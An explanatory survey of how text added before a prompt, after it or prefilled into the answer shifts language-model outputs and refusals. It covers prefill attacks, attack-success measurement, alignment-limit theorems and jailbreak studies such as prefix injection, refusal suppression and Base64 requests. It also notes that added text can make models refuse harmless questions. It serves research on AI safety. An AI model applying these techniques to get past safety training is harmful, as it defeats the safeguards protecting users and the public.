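# How text added before or after a prompt changes what language models say and refuse

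## Where text can be added, and what it can change

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Because the continuation depends on the whole input, a short fixed text before a request, after it, or at the start of the answer can change the answer's language, format or tone, and sometimes whether the model answers at all. Developers add such text to get, for example, a reply that other software can read. Other people add it to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give. Added text can also make a model refuse a harmless question.

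### Tokens and the chat template

A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the sequence so far. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write this probability as P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the request, yₜ is the next token, and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the tokens already in the answer. The first words of an answer are therefore input for the later ones, just as the user's words are.

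Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, explains how models handle conversations with separate turns. Training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train the base model further on text in the form of messages to produce a chat model. A chat model still continues a single sequence of tokens. The chat template supplies the special tokens that mark where the system turn (the developer's standing instructions), the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin and end.

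In one of the guide's examples, the system instruction is to answer in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model receives a single string containing, in this order: a marker that opens the system turn, the pirate instruction, an end marker, a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, an end marker, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Whatever the model writes after that last marker is the answer, which in the guide begins with "Matey".

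Without that last marker, Hugging Face warns, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The markers differ between models, even between two chat models built on the same base, and using the wrong ones makes performance much worse. The division between the user's words and the model's words is therefore a convention the model learned from its training data. Nothing in next-token prediction itself prevents someone else from writing part of the model's reply.

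### Three places, and who can write to them

Take the request "Name three rivers in France." Text can go in before it, after it, or past the marker that opens the answer.

| Place | Where it stands | Harmless example | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt prefix | Before the request, inside the input | "This is for a class of ten-year-olds." | Any user; a developer; someone running an open-weight model |
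| Prompt suffix | After the request, before the answer begins | "Reply in French." | Any user; a developer; someone running an open-weight model |
| Prefill | At the start of the answer | "1. The Loire" | A developer, if the provider allows it; someone running an open-weight model |

An ordinary user of a chat application controls only the text of the user's turn, so they can add a prefix or a suffix but not a prefill, which is text already in place at the start of the model's answer. A user can type "begin your answer with the Loire", but this is a suffix containing an instruction, which the model may not follow.

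A developer who reaches a model through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) has more fields to write in. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for calls to the Claude models, lists a system prompt and a series of messages, each with the role of user or assistant, so a developer can write earlier "assistant" turns that no model produced. OpenAI's format for its gpt-oss models has one message for system settings and another for the developer's instructions. All of this text comes before the user's request, which makes it a prompt prefix.

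Prefill uses the same list of messages. If the last message has the assistant role, the reply continues directly from its text. Anthropic's example is a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, with the prefill "The best answer is (", after which a letter is by far the most likely next token. Some models do not accept a prefill, and LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* describes a function that checks whether a given model does. LiteLLM is a tool that connects programs to many providers' models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.6, launched on February 5, 2026, does not support prefill. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists the same restriction for Claude 4.6 and later models and for Claude Mythos Preview. A request to these models that ends with a prefill returns an error.

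These limits don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. That person controls every token of the input, including the template's markers, and can also switch off any filters around the model. The Hugging Face library has a prefill setting that removes the end marker from the final assistant message, so that the model continues that message. Its example prefill is the start of a record in JSON, a common machine-readable format. Some models write out reasoning before the answer. A prefill in the answer field ends the reasoning before the model has added anything to it, while a prefill in the reasoning field makes the model continue the reasoning from the supplied words.

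### Why refusals usually come first

Refusing is a habit that developers train into a model after the base stage. In outline, they show it harmful requests followed by refusals, or reward it when it refuses, and this raises the probability of refusing words in that situation. Struppek and colleagues describe the usual result as a high probability on refusal tokens immediately after a harmful prompt. The training examples tend to open with something like "I can't help with that", and once those words stand in the sequence, the rest of a refusal is the likeliest continuation. A helpful opening makes a helpful continuation likely in the same way. (Some researchers go further and argue that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens, a claim that goes by the name of shallow alignment.)

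Reasoning models write their reasoning first, and they can turn towards refusal there, before the visible answer starts. Anthropic does not let developers turn the reasoning off on several current models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

To illustrate what added text has to achieve, suppose a model has a 0.98 probability of opening its reply to a request with a refusal. The odds of a refusal are 0.98 to 0.02, or 49 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 49, or about 3.89. If a suffix lowers the log-odds by 5, to about −1.11, the odds fall to about 0.33 to 1, and the probability of a refusal falls to 0.33 / 1.33, or about 0.25.

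Log-odds are convenient here because a model computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. If only two openings competed, the change in log-odds would exactly equal the change in the gap between their scores. Subtracting 5 from the log-odds divides the odds by about 148, wherever they started, but the effect on the probability depends heavily on the starting probability. If the model had refused with probability 0.9999, the same suffix would have lowered that only to 0.985, and an experimenter would probably have dismissed the suffix as useless. Text can also add 5 to the log-odds, which raises a 2% chance of refusing a harmless request to about 75%.

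A prefill instead supplies the first k tokens of the model's response. Normally, the model samples its first token from P(· | x), its distribution given only the request. With a prefill, it starts at token k + 1 and samples from P(· | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ), where the ŷ's are the supplied tokens. This skips the choice of opening, which had a 0.98 chance of leading to a refusal. The model can then refuse only by changing course after an opening that did not refuse.

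Suppose the model goes on to refuse in 10% of answers that open without a refusal. With no added text, the total chance of a refusal is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.10, or about 0.98. With the suffix it is about 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10, or roughly 0.32. With the prefill it is 0.10, however likely the model was to open with a refusal on its own. Using the same 10% in all three cases overstates the chance of a later refusal when the opening implies compliance, since Struppek and colleagues point out that such an opening also makes refusal tokens less likely afterwards. A prefilled apology would have the opposite effect and would probably make the model refuse a harmless request.

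### Counting successes

Most experiments that use added text to elicit forbidden answers report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a judge marks as answered harmfully. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading because the rate counts the requests on which an attack succeeded, not the attacks that succeeded. If one of fifty attempts on a request succeeds, that request usually counts as a full success.

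The number of tries can outweigh every other factor in whether at least one succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 0.01, that is 1% with one try, 10% with ten, 39% with fifty and 98% with 392.

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues compared Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the 2023 search method behind most research on machine-found suffixes, with their own method, which adds no text and only varies the settings for picking tokens. On Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model, they reported 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG. But their method drew 392 responses per request and sent the judge the one that a scoring model ranked highest, while GCG got a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues reasonably call this comparing apples with oranges.

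They also reran the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models with 100 requests. The one-try success rate stayed around 0.2 under nearly all settings, but the rate for 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. This can happen because the one-try rate is an average over all requests. If 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do, the rate is 0.2 for both one try and 49 tries. If each request succeeds one time in five, the one-try rate is still 0.2, but the rate for 49 tries is almost 1. More random settings moved the models towards the second case by giving many requests a small chance of success instead of none.

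Repeating an unmodified request can therefore work about as well as adding text to it. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each, with highly random sampling, the success rate was 0.83. The study that supplied the requests had reported 0.88 for its best attack on that model, using a different judge. The 0.83 also calls for some caution, because Chouldechova and colleagues show that many of the 160 "harmful" requests were not harmful (one asks for tips on using adult dating apps). Still, a success rate for added text over many tries means little without the rate for the unmodified request over the same number of tries.

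Measured attack success also depends on who or what judges the answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on provoking harmful output and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. They then ran eight automated judges on the same set of answers from two old models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, to 520 harmful requests with GCG suffixes. One author labelled these answers by hand and counted 4.2% and 5.0% as successes, while the automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

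Part of the spread comes from judges measuring different things. A keyword judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success, including nonsense and jokes. It missed only 7 of the 48 successes that the human had marked, but added 27 that the human had not. A safety classifier checks whether the text falls under its own categories of harm. OpenAI's moderation classifier has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to requests for misinformation. It also receives the answer without the request, and it flagged some refusals because they mentioned bombs. When a general-purpose model is the judge, its verdicts depend on its written instructions. GPT-4o with stated criteria and a yes-or-no verdict matched the human labels most closely. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two classifiers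 flagged the story for violence, while that GPT-4o judge and a third classifier treated it as parody and did not flag it.

When a judge scores answers from 1 to 5, the success rate also depends on the cutoff. Using the same scores, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or higher as successes and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

Judge errors can bias the measured success rate. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is α times the share of real successes that the judge catches, plus (1 − α) times the share of failures that it wrongly flags. With a true rate of 5%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures reports about 9%, nearly double. Judge errors can also distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is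 right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.6 because the judge's errors lower one rate and raise the other. They suspect that nonsensical suffixes are especially likely to cause such errors, since they can produce a confused, rambling answer that the judge mistakes for compliance.

In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, one judge rated Llama 3 as significantly more vulnerable than Llama 2, another leaned toward Llama 2, and the human labels showed hardly any difference. The judges agreed more when the difference was large, and all eight scored a method that alters the model's internal activations at least 58 percentage points higher than GCG on both models.

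## What theory says added text can and cannot do

A proof can cover every possible added text, while experiments measure success rates only for the texts someone tried. But a proof applies only to models that meet its assumptions, and much of the argument in this area is about whether real models do.

### A model as a mixture of behaviours

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model as a blend of two text generators, a badly behaved one (P₋) and a well-behaved one (P₊):

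P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

Here P(s) is the probability of a whole text s, and α is the weight of the bad generator before any prompt. In this framework, safety training makes α small.

A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. After the text s, the odds of P₋ against P₊ are the starting odds, α / (1 − α), times the ratio P₋(s) / P₊(s). The same arithmetic applies to harmless behaviours. Suppose a model writes verse with weight 0.001 and prose with weight 0.999, and each line of verse placed before the question is ten times as likely under the verse generator as under the prose one. One line moves the odds from 1 : 999 to 10 : 999, which gives verse a weight of about 1%. Two lines give 9%, three give 50% and five give 99%. Each line adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the log-odds. If verse had started with a weight of one in a million, it would need three more lines to reach the same weights.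 Added lines can raise any starting weight except exactly zero, because zero times any ratio is zero.

To turn this into a theorem, Wolf and colleagues need the ratio to keep growing. They assume that, for text drawn from P₋, the expected log of the ratio for the next sentence stays above some β > 0, however much text has come before. (This expected log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.) They also score every sentence from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), and assume that P₋ has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt. Then for every ε > 0 there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than

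(1/β) (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4).

With α = 0.001, β = 2.3 and ε = 0.1, that comes to 4.6, so five lines of verse are enough.

The proof first shows that some text s of n sentences has a ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s) above e^(βn). This is because the expected log-ratio over n sentences drawn from P₋ totals more than βn, and at least one text must match or exceed that average. The proof then bounds the gap between the model's average score and that of P₋ by 2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s), which shrinks towards zero as the ratio grows.

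The same reasoning applies to some common protections. Under slightly stronger assumptions, a standing instruction to behave well lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to its own length. Drawing n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (ln n)/β sentences to the required prompt, or two sentences for a hundred answers in the verse example. In a conversation, the model's own refusals make bad behaviour harder to elicit, because P₊ is more likely to produce refusals. Added text that steers a model towards refusing works by the same multiplication in the opposite direction.

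The mixture assumption is easy to satisfy, since any distribution over text can be split into two parts. The assumption about β is much more demanding. Suppose the prose generator often quotes poems and then returns to prose. After a few lines of verse, it too gives a high probability to another line of verse, so the ratio for each new line drifts towards 1 and the odds stop growing. The same could happen with a well-behaved assistant that has learned to expect a polite answer after ugly text from a user. Wolf and colleagues extend their result to a divergence that shrinks as a power law, but if the divergence shrinks so fast that its total stays bounded, the argument no longer guarantees that the odds will grow as far as needed.

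An experiment tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody knows how to extract a bad component from a model, so the experimenters trained a copy to show the unwanted side of agreeableness, and used the copy as a stand-in for P₋ and the original for P₊. The estimated β was about 20, which multiplies the odds by roughly 485 million per sentence. When the original model was fed sentences written by the copy, its behaviour turned at about the length the fitted curve predicted, three sentences. A default aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. This is decent evidence that text in a badly behaved voice shifted that model's behaviour toward it, but weaker evidence that the model already contained a bad component, because the experimenters had to build one.

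Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained model, which had no safety training. The required length depends mainly on ln(1/α) divided by β, so with this increase in β, training that cut α from one in a hundred to one in ten billion would leave the length about the same. They suggest, only as a conjecture, that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

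*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses the same Bayesian view to study the limits of prompting. It treats a trained network as a predictor over the tasks in its training data, and a prompt as evidence about which task is at hand. In this view, a prompt can make the network favor some of those tasks over others, but it can't add a new one. The paper derives criteria for when an optimal prompt for a target task exists and when none does, so that only changing the model's weights will help.

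### Which outputs a few tokens can force

The mixture theorem concerns average behaviour and measures prompt length in sentences. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) addresses a narrower question about exact outputs, using definitions from control theory, the engineering study of steering a system through its inputs.

An experimenter adds a control text u of at most k tokens to a fixed text x₀, and the software always picks the most likely next token. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some u makes the model produce y, and a model is output controllable if every output is reachable from every x₀. Nobody can check every combination, so Bhargava and colleagues define a version that can be tested on a sample. Given a dataset of pairs (x₀, y), a model is k-ε controllable if y is unreachable within k tokens for at most a share ε of the pairs. They exclude the trivial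 case in which the experimenter writes y directly, which is equivalent to prefilling the whole answer.

Short added text cannot make a model produce every possible longer output. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^k control texts of length k, so they can produce at most V^k different outputs, but there are V^N possible outputs of N tokens. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, tried each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-7B's vocabulary as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. They also point out that a fixed token cannot impose an arbitrary rule for answering requests, because even if requests and answers are one token long, there are V^V such rules and only V tokens.

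Bhargava and colleagues measured the case that is easiest to study, a single output token, by placing the control text before a passage from Wikipedia. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all from 2023 and not trained to refuse. They used their own method to search for control texts of up to three tokens, and GCG for those of four to ten.

| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 tokens |
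|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the passage | Over 97% on all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated likeliest | At least 85% on all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% on Falcon-7b |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because the real next token is often already the model's first choice. The last row is more striking because some tokens from the very bottom of the ranking became the most likely after four or fewer tokens were added. Among the tokens that the search succeeded in making most likely, the number of added tokens needed was almost unrelated to the starting rank. All three figures are lower bounds, since a search can fail even when a working control text exists.

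This is in tension with the mixture theorem, in which rarer behaviours need longer prompts, but doesn't strictly contradict it. The theorem gives an upper limit on the length needed, based on prompts made of text typical of the rare behaviour. A search through arbitrary strings may find a much shorter prompt. Forcing one token is also a smaller change than shifting how a model behaves. It may still matter for refusals, because the first few tokens of a response often determine whether the model refuses, but these experiments didn't include a model that refuses.

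### Inside one attention head

Both lines of work so far consider only the model's inputs and outputs, while Petrov and colleagues study its internal workings. Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and update the vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens.

The theory mainly concerns prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021). The developer places extra vectors before the input in every layer and trains them without changing the model's own weights. An ordinary text prefix also becomes a set of vectors in every layer, so a trained prefix can do anything a text prefix can, and any limit on trained prefixes also applies to text. Soft prompting falls between text prefixes and prefix-tuning, because the developer trains vectors only at the input and the model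 computes the rest.

At position i, an attention head computes a score sᵢⱼ for each token j. It converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors vⱼ:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ),  tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Now add one prefix vector, with score sᵢ₀ and value v₀. The sum in the denominator gains the term exp(sᵢ₀), and nothing else changes. Let aᵢ be the weight that the prefix receives. Then every old weight shrinks by the same factor:

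A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − aᵢ) Aᵢⱼ,  t′ᵢ = aᵢ v₀ + (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ

Suppose an attention head at the end of "three rivers in France" puts weight 0.6 on "France", 0.3 on "rivers" and 0.1 on the rest. A prefix that takes half the attention reduces these weights to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. "France" still has twice the weight of "rivers", and no prefix can change that ratio. The prefix only pulls the head's output towards v₀, which is the same vector for every request, and the request affects only the strength of the pull. A prefix of n vectors can pull in up to n independent directions. However, Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes barely used this freedom, because the attention was split among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input.

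The bound that Bhargava and colleagues prove for attention follows from the same formula. Let g be the sum of exp(sᵢⱼ) over the original tokens, E the largest value of exp(score) that an added token can have, and L the greatest length of its value vector. Together, k added tokens contribute a vector of length at most L × kE / (g + kE), and at least a fraction g / (g + kE) of the original output survives. If the original output has a part of size d at right angles to the desired output, the added tokens have to cancel it. They can't if

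d > kEL / g.

With g = 100, E = 2, L = 1 and d = 0.5, any control text shorter than 25 tokens must fail. Longer text may also fail, because the bound can only show that an output is unreachable. The bound applies to a single attention layer on its own, and Bhargava and colleagues list extending it to full transformer blocks as an open problem.

Petrov and colleagues illustrate the limits of a fixed attention pattern with a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Its single attention head attended first to the smallest numbers. Retraining all the weights made the head attend first to the largest numbers, and the model learned to sort in descending order. Prefix-tuning failed to teach it this task because the head still attended first to the smallest numbers. They conclude that added context can draw out and combine skills a model already has but can't teach it a task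 that needs new attention patterns.

The derivation doesn't fully support that conclusion for a deep model. The formula compares attention with and without the prefix while holding the request's vectors fixed, which is strictly true only in the first layer. Petrov and colleagues confirmed the result in LLaMA's first layer. By the second layer, the prefix has already changed the request's vectors, so the head computes different scores from them and the ratios can change. How much they change in a large model has to be measured.

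*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the claim. It reports that prefix-tuning performs badly but still changes attention patterns significantly, and changes them more as the prefix gets longer. Its explanation is that a long prefix takes a larger share of the attention. This is consistent with the one-head formula, in which only the ratios between the original tokens' shares stay fixed. If that explanation is right, the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

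The result also applies differently to prefixes and suffixes. In most chat models, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. A text prefix comes before the request, so its vectors are the same for every request. A text suffix's vectors are partly computed from the request, so their pull on the answer can depend on what the user asked. Petrov and colleagues note that their limit covers trained vectors placed after the input in every layer, but not soft prompts placed there. A suffix can't alter the request's vectors, since those come earlier. This may be why *Prefix-Tuning* found that trained vectors did worse between the input and the answer than before the input, since in between they could neither react to the request nor change how the model represented it. A suffix made of words can react to the request but can't change how the model represents it. Researchers have since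 measured how strongly some suffixes draw attention.

### Universal prompts for purpose-built models

Other proofs seem to show the opposite, that a prompt can make a transformer compute almost anything. Petrov and colleagues themselves construct, for any vocabulary and output length, a transformer that produces any desired sequence when given the right single soft-prompt vector. Each number in the vector encodes one token of the output, and the network reads them off. No attention pattern has to change, because the network only looks up answers in its prompt. They argue that models trained on ordinary text don't work like that.

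*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) also constructs a transformer that can approximate any function from a broad class when given a suitable soft prompt. It gives a condition under which other transformers cannot learn certain datasets from any prompt. In *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) put an upper limit on how large the specially constructed transformer has to be. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a prefix-tuned transformer needs only a single attention head to approximate any continuous function. The survey adds that the proof does not guarantee that training would find the prefix, and that the discrete case remains unexplored. Text is discrete, so this leaves a large gap in the theory of prompts made of words rather than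 trained vectors.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) objects that the earlier proofs rely on weights chosen to suit the prompt, and studies arbitrary transformers instead. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) uses random weights instead of purpose-built ones, but it also relies on soft prompts. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), the prompt makes a transformer imitate another neural network, which yields error bounds for smooth functions. None of these results contradicts the one-head result. What a prompt can do depends heavily on how the weights process it, and a network that can run a program from its prompt does not need the prompt to change its attention pattern.

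### Finding the text and using it again

A proof that a prompt exists is of little use to someone who has to write it. Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for the behaviours they examined in Llama models. Dividing the first by the second gives a prompt length of one to six sentences, before the smaller terms are included. The formula can't give a length for a behaviour that nobody has measured.

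Finding the text is a separate difficulty. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, according to Bhargava and colleagues, so there are about 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token strings. GCG searches this space using gradients, which requires access to the model's internals. Wolf and colleagues avoid the search by sampling text from a badly behaved copy of the model, but someone has to train that copy first.

The proofs also provide little evidence about reuse. Bhargava and colleagues searched for a separate control text for each passage and target, so their figures don't show whether one text would work on many requests. The mixture picture gives more reason to expect reuse to work, at least within one model, because text that has already shifted the mixture weights towards a behaviour should help with any request that doesn't shift them back.

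No theorem here shows whether added text that works on one model will work on another, so what follows is only a reasonable guess. Two models trained on similar data may well contain similar components, in which case a prompt that reads like text from one of those components should affect both models. There is no similar reason to expect a string that a search has fitted to one network's attention scores to work on another network.

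## Experiments with phrases written by hand

An experimenter can quickly write a phrase like "Let's think step by step" without a search algorithm and try it on thousands of questions. This makes hand-written phrases a good test of whether one added text works on many requests. Because these phrases use ordinary words, an experimenter can also change what a phrase means while keeping its form and see whether the effect remains.

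### One sentence that raised arithmetic scores

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested the sentence "Let's think step by step" on twelve benchmarks. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They wrote "Q:" and the question, then "A:" and the sentence, and let the model continue. Because the sentence opens the answer, it is closer to a prefill than to a suffix.

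The model then wrote out some reasoning. The experimenters fed the whole text back to it with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and took the first number that followed as its answer. The comparison runs had a similar closing phrase but no step-by-step sentence.

| Benchmark | Task | Without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Arithmetic problems with several steps | 17.7% | 78.7% |
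| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Last Letter | Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| AddSub | Simple addition and subtraction | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 68.8% | 64.6% |

PaLM, a much larger model from Google, improved by similar amounts on the first two. Small models gained little or nothing, which fits the view that a prompt can only draw out skills the model learned in training. The sentence also helped only on problems that took several steps.

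Some of the other gains came from a weak baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% without the sentence, far below what random guessing would achieve. When Kojima and colleagues used the closing phrase "The answer is" in both conditions, the score without the sentence rose to 54.3%, slightly above the 52.3% with it. Most of the apparent gain had come from how they asked for the final answer. The arithmetic gain depended much less on the closing phrase. The same change raised the MultiArith baseline only from 17.7% to 22.7%, while the score with the sentence stayed at about 79%.

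### The same sentence in models that already reason

Researchers call written-out reasoning a chain of thought, or CoT. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* pooled results from more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. It found that asking for reasoning produced large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, asking for it made almost no difference unless the question or response contained an equals sign.

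Asking for step-by-step reasoning still affected some models in 2025. *QuantumBench* (2025) tested this on ten models without built-in reasoning, using questions about quantum science. GPT-4.1 gained the most accuracy but cost considerably more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning whether or not they are asked to. *ReasonLab* (2026) compared eight prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions, separating models running with reasoning from those running without it. It compared scores only on combinations of model and dataset tested with all eight techniques. Adding a phrase that asks for reasoning raised scores by about four percentage points when the model was not already reasoning and had no measurable effect when it was. The finding of no measurable effect comes from only four open-weight set-ups. *ReasonLab* also used different questions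 from Kojima and colleagues, so the difference between their 61-point gain and its four-point gain isn't a clean measure of how much the effect has shrunk.

Two other sources support this. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports only marginal gains from asking reasoning models to think step by step. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide from the time of the o3 and o4-mini models, says the request is unnecessary for reasoning models and can sometimes hinder them.

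Papers disagree more about worked examples, a longer kind of prefix. *Soft Guidance* found that examples taken from the test's own dataset made reasoning models significantly worse, and suggests that matching the style and format of the examples distracts a model from the problem. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) argues that examples still help reasoning models and reduce overthinking.

The log-odds arithmetic may explain why the sentence's effect shrank. If a model already reasons on 99% of questions, a phrase that adds 5 to the log-odds raises that share only to 99.99%. A phrase can therefore lose its measurable effect even if the model remains just as responsive to it.

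### Asking for agreement and forbidding refusal

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) is the best-known study of how hand-written phrases affect refusal. It tested jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The study used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests and kept another 317 aside to check the strongest methods. The experimenters read every answer and marked it as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They did not score accuracy or usefulness, so an on-topic answer could count as a success even if it was wrong or useless.

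Two of the thirty methods are simple instructions. The first, which Wei and colleagues call prefix injection, asks the model to begin its answer with a set phrase that sounds agreeable. "Prefix" here means the start of the answer. A prefill is different because it supplies the opening instead of asking the model to write it. The second method, refusal suppression, gives the model a list of rules against apologies, disclaimers and common refusal words.

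Each method had a control that kept the form and changed the content. In the first control, the prompt asked the model to begin with "Hello!". In the second, the experimenters reversed the rules, so the list told the model to consider apologising. The table gives numbers of requests, calculated from the published shares.

| Added instruction | On-topic answers from GPT-4, out of 32 | From Claude v1.3, out of 32 |
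|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Open with an agreeable phrase | 7 | 0 |
| Open with "Hello!" | 2 | 0 |
| Avoid refusal phrases | 8 | 5 |
| The same rules, reversed | 0 | 0 |

The two methods worked about equally well on GPT-4, but only the rules against refusal phrases worked on Claude. There is also good evidence that the content of the rules mattered, while the evidence for the agreeable opening is only suggestive. At best, the agreeable opening succeeded on every request where "Hello!" did and on five more. If the two openings were equally effective, five differences would all point the same way one time in sixteen. For the rules on GPT-4, the difference was eight requests to none, which would happen by chance about one time in 128.

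Combinations of methods did much better than single ones. The strongest combination got on-topic answers to 30 of the 32 requests from GPT-4 and 26 from Claude, with similar success rates on the 317 held-out requests. Wei and colleagues report that, for each model, every one of the 32 requests succeeded with at least one of 28 methods, though this counts a request as a success if any of the 28 attempts worked.

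### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues propose two causes for these successes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict.

In their account, the instruction to open agreeably works in two steps. The model writes the opening because the instruction looks harmless and training discourages refusing harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text, so the model's training to predict text then favours an answer. Rules against refusal phrases make the usual refusal words less likely, and once the model has opened some other way, the same training favours continuing with an answer.

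Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. OpenAI's objective for InstructGPT, an earlier instruction-following model, rewards answers that people prefer, but it also penalises drifting too far from the base model and rewards predicting ordinary text well. Even a perfectly trained model would have to trade off these terms. They conclude that larger models alone won't remove the conflict.

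The two controls support part of this account, since changing what the phrase asks for changed the result, but they don't isolate the cause. A model whose safety training affected little beyond the first few words of its responses would behave in much the same way, whatever terms its training objective contained. A direct test would train otherwise identical models with and without the competing terms. Wei and colleagues could not do that with commercial models, and they acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect. The agreeable opening also had no effect on Claude, which fits the hypothesis poorly because Claude too learned to follow instructions and predict text. The hypothesis explains why a phrase may work, but it doesn't explain which models will resist it.

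The second proposed cause is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training before it, so a model may understand requests in an unusual form without having learned to refuse them.

The main evidence comes from Base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 11 of the 32 requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave one, and 29 of its responses were unclear. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed on a harmless control request, so it seems to have been protected by its inability to read Base64 rather than by better safety training. This is good evidence that an ability can develop faster than the safeguards around it.

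In a control with only the request in Base64, however, the number for GPT-4 fell to three. If the strange form of the request were the whole explanation, this version should have worked nearly as well as the full one. Wei and colleagues infer that the partly written answer also affects whether the model refuses, because a model that is writing readable words can still turn towards a refusal. This is close to the first cause, in which the start of the answer shapes the rest. The two causes are probably not separate mechanisms, and many successful phrases could be classified under either after the fact.

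Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for such failures as not well enough understood.

### Phrases that push towards refusal

Added text can also make refusal more likely. The standard example is the self-reminder, a sentence placed before the user's unchanged request, with an instruction to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content. The reminder is repeated after the request. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) credits this method to Xie and colleagues (2023) and still compares newer defences with it. In the mixture theory, the reminder is evidence for the well-behaved component.

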